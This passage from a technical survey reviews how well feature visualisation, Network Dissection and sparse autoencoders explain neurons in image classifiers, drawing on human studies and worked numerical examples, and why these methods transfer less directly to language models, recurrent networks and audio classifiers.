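The optimised pictures helped a good deal, since participants in the first experiment did little better than chance without reference images, but photographs helped more in every comparison. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

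Lay people did about as well as experts. Performance also didn't differ significantly between randomly chosen feature maps and ones that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret. This is somewhat reassuring about published pictures, which are often hand-picked, but the comparison included only nine hand-picked maps.

The photographs had one advantage because the images participants had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues consider this advantage fair because people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. But participants could have matched photographs by their backgrounds, such as the grass dogs often stand on, without knowing what excited the map.

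### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Optimised pictures are supposed to isolate what causes the response, so they should do better in a test where matching backgrounds doesn't help. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed such a test, again with InceptionV1, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

They took a photograph that strongly excited a feature map and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a plain colour. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the map's activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the map more. Someone who knows that a map detects dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

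Five groups of 50 crowd workers took the test, four with different kinds of reference images and one with none. The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, and the group with optimised pictures 67%. The groups with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored between 66% and 67%. All four kinds of reference image were significantly better than having none, but the differences between them were not significant. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

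The optimised pictures therefore raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Much of the remaining accuracy probably came from guessing that the main object matters. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch.

The test also can't show whether someone understands a neuron in fine detail, because a large square can hide several things at once. Accuracy varied widely between feature maps. People did well on one that seemed to detect yellow and black together, but scored below chance on another. Even so, photographs no longer had an advantage in this test, and neither did optimised pictures, although they should have been most useful for this kind of question.

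### Larger and newer networks

Researchers had developed the optimised pictures in both experiments largely on InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million labelled photographs and others from 400 million captioned images.

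They tested 767 units, meaning feature maps in the convolutional networks and neurons in the two vision transformers. About 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and people did slightly worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than with GoogLeNet.

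Optimised pictures again helped less than photographs in all seven convolutional networks. The researchers did not make them for the transformers because they found no sound method of doing so. To avoid favouring GoogLeNet, they set the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. Optimised pictures worked better for a ResNet-50 that was trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more useful.

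The results also depended on how extreme the two photographs were. Zimmermann and colleagues first used photographs from the very top and bottom of each unit's range. They then repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the maximum. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised pictures. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the units probably weren't responding to something entirely different in the harder photographs. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly but could say little about how it responded to others.

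Even these scores may overstate what people understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine most exciting reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about what excites a unit. People should have scored 50%, but 62 participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, and 46 others scored 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Participants could still rule out whichever photograph looked like the least exciting references.

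This changes the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 scored 83% in the original experiment and the transformer ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline, by about 26 percentage points compared with 23. The experiments by Borowski and colleagues that showed one strongest image and no weakest images avoid this problem, and photographs were more helpful there too.

Better methods of making the pictures may help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test in which 174 participants predicted a network's responses more accurately with pictures from MACO, the newer method from the previous section, than with pictures from the 2017 method. But the test used only the output layer, where each neuron stands for a known category. It doesn't show that the newer pictures help with hidden neurons, which may have no such simple meaning.

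### Optimised pictures take a different route through the network

An optimised picture can excite a neuron strongly without activating the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* by making a picture for each category neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1. If a picture for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats do.

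For each layer, they compared the activations that two images produced, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is high if the neurons that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other. They made three comparisons:

- photographs of the same category, such as two cats
- photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph and the optimised picture for its category

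They then put the third result on a scale set by the other two:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.5 between two cats, 0.3 between a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between a cat and the optimised cat picture. The score is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, so in that layer the optimised picture is hardly more similar to a cat than an aeroplane is.

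The scores were close to 0 in the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Other ways of measuring the correlation gave the same result.

Low scores in the first few layers are not necessarily a problem, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in colour and texture. But the middle layers of InceptionV1 respond to textures and parts of objects, and a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the same neurons there as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

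That conclusion is somewhat broader than the test, which covers one network, one method and only neurons in the last layer. A picture for a neuron in a middle layer passes through fewer layers, so there are fewer places where its processing can differ from that of a real photograph. Methods that imitate the activations of real photographs, such as VITAL, might also score higher. But the result fits the human experiments, where optimised pictures were least useful for predicting a neuron's response to photographs that excite it moderately.

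Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its optimised pictures are completely misleading about what its neurons respond to, while barely changing how it processes photographs.

### What a maximum can and cannot guarantee

Could a better search solve the problem? Geirhos and colleagues considered a perfect one, which always finds the inputs that excite a neuron most and least, along with the activation for each. They asked how well anyone could predict the neuron's activation for any other input from these two inputs and their activations.

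Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Their theorem states that no prediction method can guarantee anything better if all one knows is that the function is a neural network. For any method and any network, there is another network with the same four facts for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input. No method can guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation for a new input is closer to the highest or the lowest, either.

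The problem arises even for a simple weighted sum. Take two neurons whose two inputs can each be anything from 0 to 1:

```
input              (0, 0)   (1, 0)   (0, 1)   (1, 1)

0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂        0        0.9      0.1       1
0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂        0        0.1      0.9       1
```

Both neurons have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so a perfect search would return the same pictures for both. But the first neuron depends almost entirely on the first input, and the second almost entirely on the second input. With only one input, the two extremes would be enough to determine the neuron's response, because two points determine a straight line.

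The two neurons in this example share a best input only because each input value is limited separately. If the norm of the whole input were fixed instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, their best inputs would differ. Changing the limit does not provide such a simple way to distinguish neurons in deep networks.

The extremes alone give a guarantee only if one already knows a great deal about the function. It is enough to know that it is constant or a straight line in a single input. Knowing that the activation can change only very slowly with the input helps somewhat, since it can show which extreme a new activation is closer to. A guarantee does not follow from the function always rising with its inputs, being convex (bowl-shaped), or being a network trained in the usual way.

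The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't imply that the pictures are usually misleading. People did predict responses better with them than without. The theorem also applies only to someone who knows nothing but the extremes. A researcher who also measures a neuron's response to many ordinary inputs has more evidence.

### Single neurons and random directions

Pictures may also fail because a neuron might not stand for any one thing. Most of the methods so far assume that it does. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) cast doubt on this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that the images that most excited a single neuron had something in common, as others had reported. They then did the same for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the activations in a layer. The images that gave the highest sums seemed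 to have just as much in common.

If any random mixture of neurons seems to mean something, one neuron's apparent meaning is weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent that meaning. People may simply be good at finding a theme in any small group of images that a network treats alike.

However, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found evidence in *Object detectors emerge in deep scene CNNs* that people can tell what a neuron responds to. They studied a network that had learned to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, without any labels for objects. People looked at the image regions that most excited each neuron, wrote down what the regions had in common and marked any that didn't fit. Many neurons responded to particular kinds of object, and one detected table lamps. This shows that neurons can learn to detect objects without object labels, but the study did not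 compare these neurons with random directions.

### Network Dissection and the rotation test

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced human judgement with a measurement that they could apply to neurons and random directions alike. They assembled photographs in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Their method tests whether a feature map picks out the same pixels:

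1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the map's activations.
2. Find the threshold that only the strongest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that both the map and the people marked by the number that either of them marked.
5. Label the map with the concept that has the highest score, if the score is above 0.04.

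Suppose a map marks 100 pixels, people have marked 150 pixels as lamps, and 50 pixels are in both groups. Together the two groups cover 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200 = 0.25.

The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share 8% of their pixels. A map that counts as a lamp detector may therefore respond mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

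People also checked the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes. In layer 5, raters agreed with earlier human descriptions of 194 of the 256 feature maps. For those maps, a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions, and raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels. In layer 1, the figures were 82% and 37%. The automatic labels did worse there largely because the collection had few concepts for the simple patterns in that layer.

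To test the claim about random directions, they rotated the 256 activations at each position in layer 5. A rotation replaces the activations with the same number of weighted sums, without losing any information. Here is an example with two neurons, one for lamps and one for beds:

```
                       lamp photograph    bed photograph

original activations       (5, 0)             (0, 5)

0.8 × first + 0.6 × second     4                  3
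0.6 × first - 0.8 × second     3                 -4
```

In the original activations, each number stands for one object. After the change, the first number is high for both lamps and beds. The next layer could still recover the original values by applying the reverse calculation, so the network could classify images exactly as well as before. (Strictly, the example also includes a reflection, which makes no difference to this point.)

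After a random rotation, the number of different concepts with a matching map fell by 80%, and smaller rotations led to smaller falls. If meaningful directions were equally common everywhere, rotation would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. So the original neurons are special, at least in this layer of this network, and it makes more sense to look at them individually than to look at random mixtures of them.

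The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different tests. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the top images had something in common, which people can often find, while Bau and colleagues asked whether the marked regions matched a named concept. A random direction could pass the first test with a vague theme such as "round things indoors" and fail the second. Even with the 80% fall, random directions still matched some concepts.

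The rotation test shows only that neurons are better than random directions, not that they are the best directions. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) cites later findings that a network usually represents one concept with several neurons, and that one neuron contributes to several concepts.

Labels can also fail on new images. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, described neurons by measurable properties, such as edges and textures, and tested the descriptions on photographs they had set aside. Of 48,013 neuron-property pairs, 27.4% passed. The share was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones. Properties such as edges and textures may be poorly suited to describing deep layers, so the low share does not show that those neurons have no meaning.

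### Several features in one neuron

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. These directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so features have to share neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. Lamps have the direction (1, 0), beds (0, 1) and cars (0.6, 0.8). A car of strength 5 produces activations (3, 4). The first neuron responds to lamps and cars, and the second to beds and cars, so both are polysemantic even though each feature has its own direction.

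If an optimised picture for the first neuron shows only a lamp, people will be surprised when a photograph of a car excites the neuron. This may partly explain why people find it hard to predict responses below the maximum.

The sparse autoencoders from the previous section try to recover the separate features by rewriting a list of activations e as

e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction, each z is the strength of the corresponding feature, and there are usually more features than neurons. In the example, the autoencoder could explain the activations (3, 4) as a lamp of strength 3 and a bed of strength 4, or as a car of strength 5. Both are exact. A standard version of the method penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it favours the car. The 2010 deconvolutional networks balanced accuracy against sparsity in the same way,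 but they rebuilt images instead of activations and needed a search for every image. A sparse autoencoder learns to compute the strengths in one step.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer's activations for randomly chosen image patches. It argues that people should be able to test an explanation by experiment. Researchers can change the strength of one feature, rebuild the activations and check how the network's output changes.

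Colin and colleagues tested whether people can understand such features. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and showed participants a MACO picture for each feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active. Participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought the feature would be active. They had no answer options to choose between, so they could not work by elimination, and a click on a place with average activity scored 50 out of 100. In another test, people described the features in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants in all.

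The median score was 86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of about the same size, trained on captions or on images alone. People could locate the features fairly well, but better general-purpose models did not have clearer features. People were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, which scored lowest in the clicking test, so a feature that seems easy to understand may not be.

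The study can't show how much the optimised pictures contributed, because participants always saw the photographs and heatmaps as well. The scores also depended on heatmaps that were only estimates, though scoring the same clicks with another kind of heatmap gave broadly the same ranking.

It is also unclear how to recognise a good sparse autoencoder without asking people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted an automatic score from research on language models. A language model writes an explanation of a feature from captions of the patches in five images and the feature's activation on each patch. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the activations in ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

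They checked this score in a study with people. The usual measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how few features it uses at once, correlated neither with this score nor with each other. An autoencoder can therefore do well on its training objective and still have features that people can't interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite several studies in which the features were unstable or fragile.

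### Curve detectors

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised pictures to explore a network but not to confirm what a neuron does. Other evidence can provide that confirmation. An example is a group of neurons in the mixed3b layer of InceptionV1, whose optimised pictures show curves, at a different angle for each neuron. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues treated the idea that these neurons detect curves as a hypothesis and tested it in several ways.

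They first looked at photographs from the whole range of each neuron's activations, not only the top. Strong activations came mostly from curves, and weaker ones more often from rough approximations of curves. A picture of what activates a neuron most can't provide this kind of evidence.

They also drew artificial curves, varied the angle and the radius, and recorded the activations. A graph of a neuron's activation against a property such as angle is called a tuning curve. The two edge filters from the first section of this report show what such graphs look like. Suppose that the brightness of an image rises by 2 per pixel in some direction. With a bias of −6, the two filters respond as follows as the direction turns from left-to-right (0°) to top-to-bottom (90°):

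```
angle                  0°    15°    30°    45°    60°    75°    90°

upright-edge filter   6.0    5.6    4.4    2.5     0      0      0
level-edge filter      0      0      0     2.5    4.4    5.6    6.0
```

Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited a curve detector. As the neuron gradually stopped responding, the detector for the next angle responded more strongly. This is strong evidence that the neurons detect the same shape at different angles, because a neuron that responded to something else in the photographs would not be expected to fit this sequence.

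In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues examined the circuit that computes these responses, meaning the group of neurons involved and the weights between them. The curve detectors receive much of their input from earlier neurons that detect lines and simpler curves. The weights from a line detector are positive where the line would follow the curve and negative where the line would cross it.

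A simplified detector for an arch shows how this works. It combines three line detectors at three positions:

```
                     left    middle    right

rising line   /        1        0       -1
level line    -        0        1        0
falling line  \       -1        0        1
```

An arch has a rising line on the left, a level one in the middle and a falling one on the right, so the sum is 3. A straight rising line gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a straight level line gives 1, and an upside-down arch gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. With a bias of −1 and a ReLU, the neuron's activation is 2 for the arch and 0 for the other shapes. Someone who knew what the line detectors responded to could work out from these weights that the neuron detects arches, without needing a picture for it.

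As a final test, Cammarata and colleagues built their own curve detectors. They set the weights by hand instead of training them, following the rules they had found in InceptionV1. These neurons responded to curves in much the same way as the originals. If the researchers had misunderstood an important part of the circuit, their copy would probably not have worked.

Each of these tests could have contradicted the optimised pictures, but none did. The agreement is convincing because the tests have different weaknesses. Artificial curves leave out most of what photographs contain, labelling photographs depends on human judgement, and reading the weights depends on knowing what the earlier neurons detect. Rare responses to something other than curves are still possible, and the researchers could not explain many of the smaller weights.

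Curves are also unusually easy to study. An angle and a radius describe most of what matters about a curve, so researchers can draw examples that cover nearly all the possibilities. There are also only a few layers of weights between a curve detector and the pixels. Dog faces can't all be described by a short list of numbers, and a neuron that seems to detect them has many more layers below it.

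## Why do these methods carry over less directly to text and other sequences?

A sequence, such as a sentence or a recording, is an ordered list of items of any length. Networks that process sequences have gradients, so backpropagation works in them as it does in image classifiers. But a person often can't look at a gradient or an optimised input for a sequence as they can for an image. Text consists of separate words that can't change gradually, a neuron may depend on everything earlier in the sequence, and many networks recompute some of their weights for every input.

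A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. A recurrent network then takes in one item at a time and keeps a state, which is a list of activations that it updates at every step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the update with a formula of the form

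h(t) = F(h(t − 1), x(t))

where x(t) is the current item, h(t) is the state, and F is the same at every step. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text. At each position it computes how much weight to give the other positions, or only the earlier ones in models that generate text, and adds up information from them in those proportions. This operation is called attention.

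### A gradient step lands between words

Activation maximisation and gradient-based feature inversion both change the input in small steps. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to apply such methods to BERT, a transformer language model. They point out that a pixel can shift gradually from green to red, but nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense. *ContextBench* (2025), a test of methods for finding texts that activate chosen features, also gives separate tokens as the reason feature visualisation is harder for language.

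Embeddings consist of ordinary numbers, so a program can change them by any amount, but most of the resulting lists of numbers don't belong to any word. Suppose a vocabulary has three words and a neuron has the weights (0, 1):

```
                         embedding      activation

word A                   ( 1,   0  )        0
word B                   ( 0.8, 0.6)        0.6
word C                   (-1,   0  )        0

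best input of norm 1     ( 0,   1  )        1
```

The search ends at (0, 1), which doesn't correspond to any word, and the best available word gives only 0.6. Moving to the nearest word after every step doesn't help if the steps are small. A step of 0.1 from word A leads to (1, 0.1), whose nearest word is still A, so the search never leaves A.

In this example, the word nearest to the best input is also the best word. This is always true when a neuron computes a weighted sum and all the embeddings have the same norm. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) found that it is rarely true of neurons in a real language model. They searched for the best one-word input for each of 924 neurons in BERT, which represents each of its 30,522 tokens with 768 numbers. The search could set those numbers to any values,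 whether or not they matched a real word.

The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary. The average cosine similarity between an optimised input and the nearest word was only 0.124, compared with 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

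Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single words capture only about 3% of what a neuron can respond to. This probably reads too much into the 42.5, because their search used no prior. On images, such a search also finds inputs that strongly activate a neuron but never occur in practice. Testing only single words also underestimates how strongly neurons that detect phrases can respond. But the experiment is good evidence that the best point in embedding space can't simply be translated into the nearest word.

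Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had seen the same problem in two small recurrent networks trained on image captions. The optimised embeddings had an average similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word, and replacing them with those words produced phrases that activated the neurons less strongly than phrases from existing text. A workaround that gradually forces the search towards real words produced phrases that did better than existing text in these networks, but it gave unpredictable results when Bäuerle and Wexler used it on BERT.

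The gradient is also an unreliable guide to which word to try next, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a word is a large one. Bäuerle and Wexler describe a neuron in BERT that responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar embeddings. A search among those words would have had little to guide it to "for".

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how noisy the gradient is in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. For 50 sparse autoencoder features, they tried replacement tokens from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest. Tokens near the top of this ranking raised a feature's activation hardly more often than tokens near the bottom, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top.

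### An embedding is not a picture

Researchers can display the gradient for a photograph as another image. The gradient for a text has one number for each entry of each word's embedding, and a single entry usually means nothing to a person, so researchers reduce the numbers for each word to a single score and colour the word by that score.

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) scored each word by adding up its squared gradients in a recurrent network that rated film reviews. A word with the gradients 0.3 and −0.4 gets 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Like a saliency map, this score doesn't show whether the word counts for or against a category. The ten highest-scoring words for "very positive" included "broken-down" and "mournfully".

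Words coloured by their influence are easy to read, but they show less than a picture does. A trace from a photograph can show a dog's eye without the surrounding fur. A coloured word shows which part of the text had influence, but not whether the word's meaning, grammar or spelling mattered.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that a neuron's activation can usually be differentiated with respect to the embeddings, so computing a gradient is not the difficulty. They call their search for texts that strongly activate a neuron "dreaming" because "feature visualization" seemed the wrong name for a method with no visual content.

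### The same activation can have different histories

A neuron in a convolutional layer has a fixed receptive field, whereas a neuron in a recurrent network can depend on the whole sequence so far. Take a single neuron that adds half of its previous activation to the current input:

h(t) = x(t) + 0.5 h(t − 1), with h(0) = 0

Here are its activations for three different sequences:

```
input          h(1)   h(2)   h(3)

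(0, 0, 2)        0      0      2
(0, 4, 0)        0      4      2
(8, 0, 0)        8      4      2
```

The final activation is 2 for all three sequences, so it does not show whether a recent small input or an earlier large one caused it. The gradient does not either, because it is always (0.25, 0.5, 1). Multiplying each input by its gradient gives (0, 0, 2), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which identifies the cause but requires the recorded input.

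The growing receptive field also makes examples harder to display. Zeiler and Fergus could print an image patch beside each trace. At the thousandth word of a text, however, a neuron's receptive field can be a thousand words long, so there is no short passage to print beside its activation. The difference is partly one of degree, since receptive fields in AlexNet's fifth layer already cover most of the image.

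A transformer's state generally does distinguish between different pasts, even though the recurrent neuron in the example does not. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts almost surely produce different states at the last token in transformers that don't use later tokens. The recurrent neuron shows the idea behind the proof. With a weight of r instead of 0.5, its final activations are 2, 4r and 8r², which are all equal only if r is exactly 0.5. At 0.51 they are 2, 2.04 and 2.08. Training starts from random weights, which have no chance of landing on such an exact value, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that training doesn't move them to one either.

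The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and rounding can make two different states equal. However, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two texts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six language models. The theorem concerns the exact values of a whole state, a long list of numbers, so a person who sees that one neuron has an activation of about 2 still can't tell what caused it.

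Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the text if they have a layer's states at every position. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their program can work from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the text is "a b". The program tries each of the three as the first token, and only "a" reproduces the first stored state. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the results with the second stored state. It helps here that tokens are discrete, because the program can check each candidate exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the text efficiently from the last state alone.

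Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a search more like the one for images. For each position in a text, they freely adjusted an embedding until GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produced nearly the stored state, then looked for a matching token nearby. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly. Doubling the number of steps and checking up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised the share to 97.5%. In most of the failures, therefore, the search had stopped close to the right token but closer to others.

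Bäuerle and Wexler also had more success rebuilding a sentence from a whole layer of BERT than exciting a single neuron. They recovered more of the sentence from early layers than from later ones. In the reconstructions from some layers, "interests" replaced "duties" and "venues" replaced "sites", which suggests that those layers had kept the rough meaning but not the exact word. Feature inversion thus carries over to text fairly well and produces readable results.

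### Weights that depend on the input

A deconvnet applies the transpose of a fixed filter and uses switches to put each signal back in place. Many recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, have no such fixed path for their signals because they contain gates. The network computes each gate, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input and state, then multiplies another signal by it to control how much of that signal passes.

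A gate of 0.5 turns a signal of 4 into 2, and a gate of 0.1 turns a signal of 20 into 2. The signal's effective weight changes with the gate, so there is no single filter to transpose. It is also unclear how to divide the 2 between the gate and the signal when working back towards the input. If the 2 were the sum of 1.5 and 0.5, each term could be credited with the amount it added, but setting either factor of a product to 0 removes the whole 2.

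Arras and colleagues faced this problem when they extended layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output among the inputs layer by layer, to LSTMs. Their rule gives the whole amount to the signal and nothing to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect by setting the size of the product. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies the rule similarly, on the grounds that designers added gates to control the flow of information, not to carry it. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) cites evidence that the method works poorly on LSTMs if gates receive a share, and treats the gates as weights that change at every step.

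In the film reviews, this method distinguished words that supported a category from words that counted against it more reliably than the squared gradients did. But the rule gives no credit or blame to a word that acts only through a gate, even if changing that word would greatly change the output. For example, if "good" supplies a signal of 4 and "not" lowers the gate from 1 to 0.5, the rule assigns the remaining 2 entirely to "good".

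A ReLU in an image classifier acts like a gate, since it multiplies its input by either 1 or 0. Fixing an LSTM's gates at their recorded values is much like storing the ReLU masks, and a transformer's attention weights can be fixed in the same way. But attention mixes information from many positions, whereas a max-pooling switch records only one. If a transformer adds up information from three words with the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there is no single word to send the signal back to.

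In recurrent networks, gradients can also vanish over long distances. The neuron in the earlier example halves an input's influence at every step, so only about a millionth is left after 20 steps. Pascanu and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks exponentially in a linear recurrent network if the largest eigenvalue of its recurrent weights is below 1. For a single neuron, this eigenvalue is the weight on its previous activation, which is 0.5 in the example.

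Vanishing gradients are a serious problem for training but less of one for interpreting a finished network, because a tiny gradient may correctly indicate that an early word has little influence. A tiny gradient is misleading, however, when a neuron has reached its limit, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example of an output that stops rising. It also gives a gradient search almost no information about how to change the early part of the input. LSTMs reduce the problem by carrying part of the state forward with a fixed weight of 1, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). Transformers largely avoid it because attention connects distant positions directly.

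### Text classifiers without gates or long histories

Convolutional text classifiers make it possible to isolate the effect of individual words because they have fixed filters, short receptive fields and max pooling. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes the usual design, in which each filter slides over short phrases and max pooling keeps that filter's strongest response in the whole text.

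Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained such networks to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with filters two to four words long. They note that visualisation methods for images don't simply apply to text, because they assume a continuous input. Tracing an activation is nevertheless easy, since each pooled value comes from one phrase, and the phrase is already readable. The phrase's score is also a sum of one score per word, so it is clear how much each word contributed. For one filter in a network trained on product reviews:

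```
                             word scores           total

still working perfect        1.58   1.22   3.62    6.42
saves delight invaluable     2.52   2.29   4.19    9.00
```

"Still working perfect" had the highest score of all the phrases in the reviews. Jacovi and colleagues built the other phrase by trying every word in the vocabulary in each place and keeping the one that scored highest. This is activation maximisation without a gradient, and it always finds the true maximum, but the result is not a phrase anyone would write. On average, the best real phrases scored about 30% less than the best possible ones.

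The method can therefore work even though words are discrete. The exhaustive search works here because each word adds its own score, so the program can choose the words one at a time. In a deep network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so the program would have to test combinations. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word texts.

These traces can mislead because max pooling returns a filter's highest-scoring phrase even when nothing in the text matches what the filter detects. Jacovi and colleagues set a minimum score for each filter and discarded pooled values below it. This removed about 44% of the values without lowering accuracy, so many of the traced phrases had been irrelevant to the network's answer.

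Some filters also responded to several kinds of phrase. One detected both phrases like "am so grateful" and phrases beginning with "go wrong", which in these reviews mostly followed "can't" or "won't". Others responded to the absence of a word. One filter gave "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42 but "is not good" only 1.70, because "not" in the middle position contributed −3.4. Tracing the filter's response back to "is surprisingly good" would not show that "not" lowers its score.

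### Sound is a sequence without separate words

Audio is also a sequence, but unlike text, its values can change gradually. In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016) trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell ballads, dance music and hip-hop apart. Its input was a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, so they could use Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet almost unchanged. Spectrograms are hard to interpret by eye, so they also turned the traces back into sound.

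Features in the first layer mostly responded to the beginnings of notes and drum beats. One feature in the third layer picked out the kick drum with very good sound quality. The features in the fifth layer were hard to name by sight or by ear, so the researchers described them as textures.

These sounds have the same weakness as the image traces. A program needs both the strength and the phase of each wave to produce sound, but a spectrogram contains only the strength. Choi and colleagues took the phase from the original recording, so part of what a listener recognises may come from the recording rather than the neuron. They described only selected features, on four pieces of music.

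The choice of input also matters. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) explains that many audio classifiers use a compressed frequency scale, which can't be converted back exactly. Its method instead marks parts of the full spectrogram and reuses the original phase.

Feature inversion also works on sound, though how well depends on the network. In *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) trained a music generator to rebuild five-second clips from the features of several networks. They then checked whether each rebuilt clip was closer to its own source than to any other clip in a collection of 26,367. This was true for 89.4% of clips with EnCodec, which was built to compress and restore audio. With VGGish, a sound classifier, it was true for only 0.4%, though that is still about a hundred times better than chance.

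Much of this difference comes from how finely the features divide the sound. EnCodec produces 128 numbers 150 times a second, while VGGish produces 128 about once a second. For ConvNeXt, another classifier, keeping the features for different frequencies separate instead of averaging them raised the share from 9.4% to 35.2%. The generator fills in whatever is missing, so a rebuilt clip can have the right instruments but the wrong notes.

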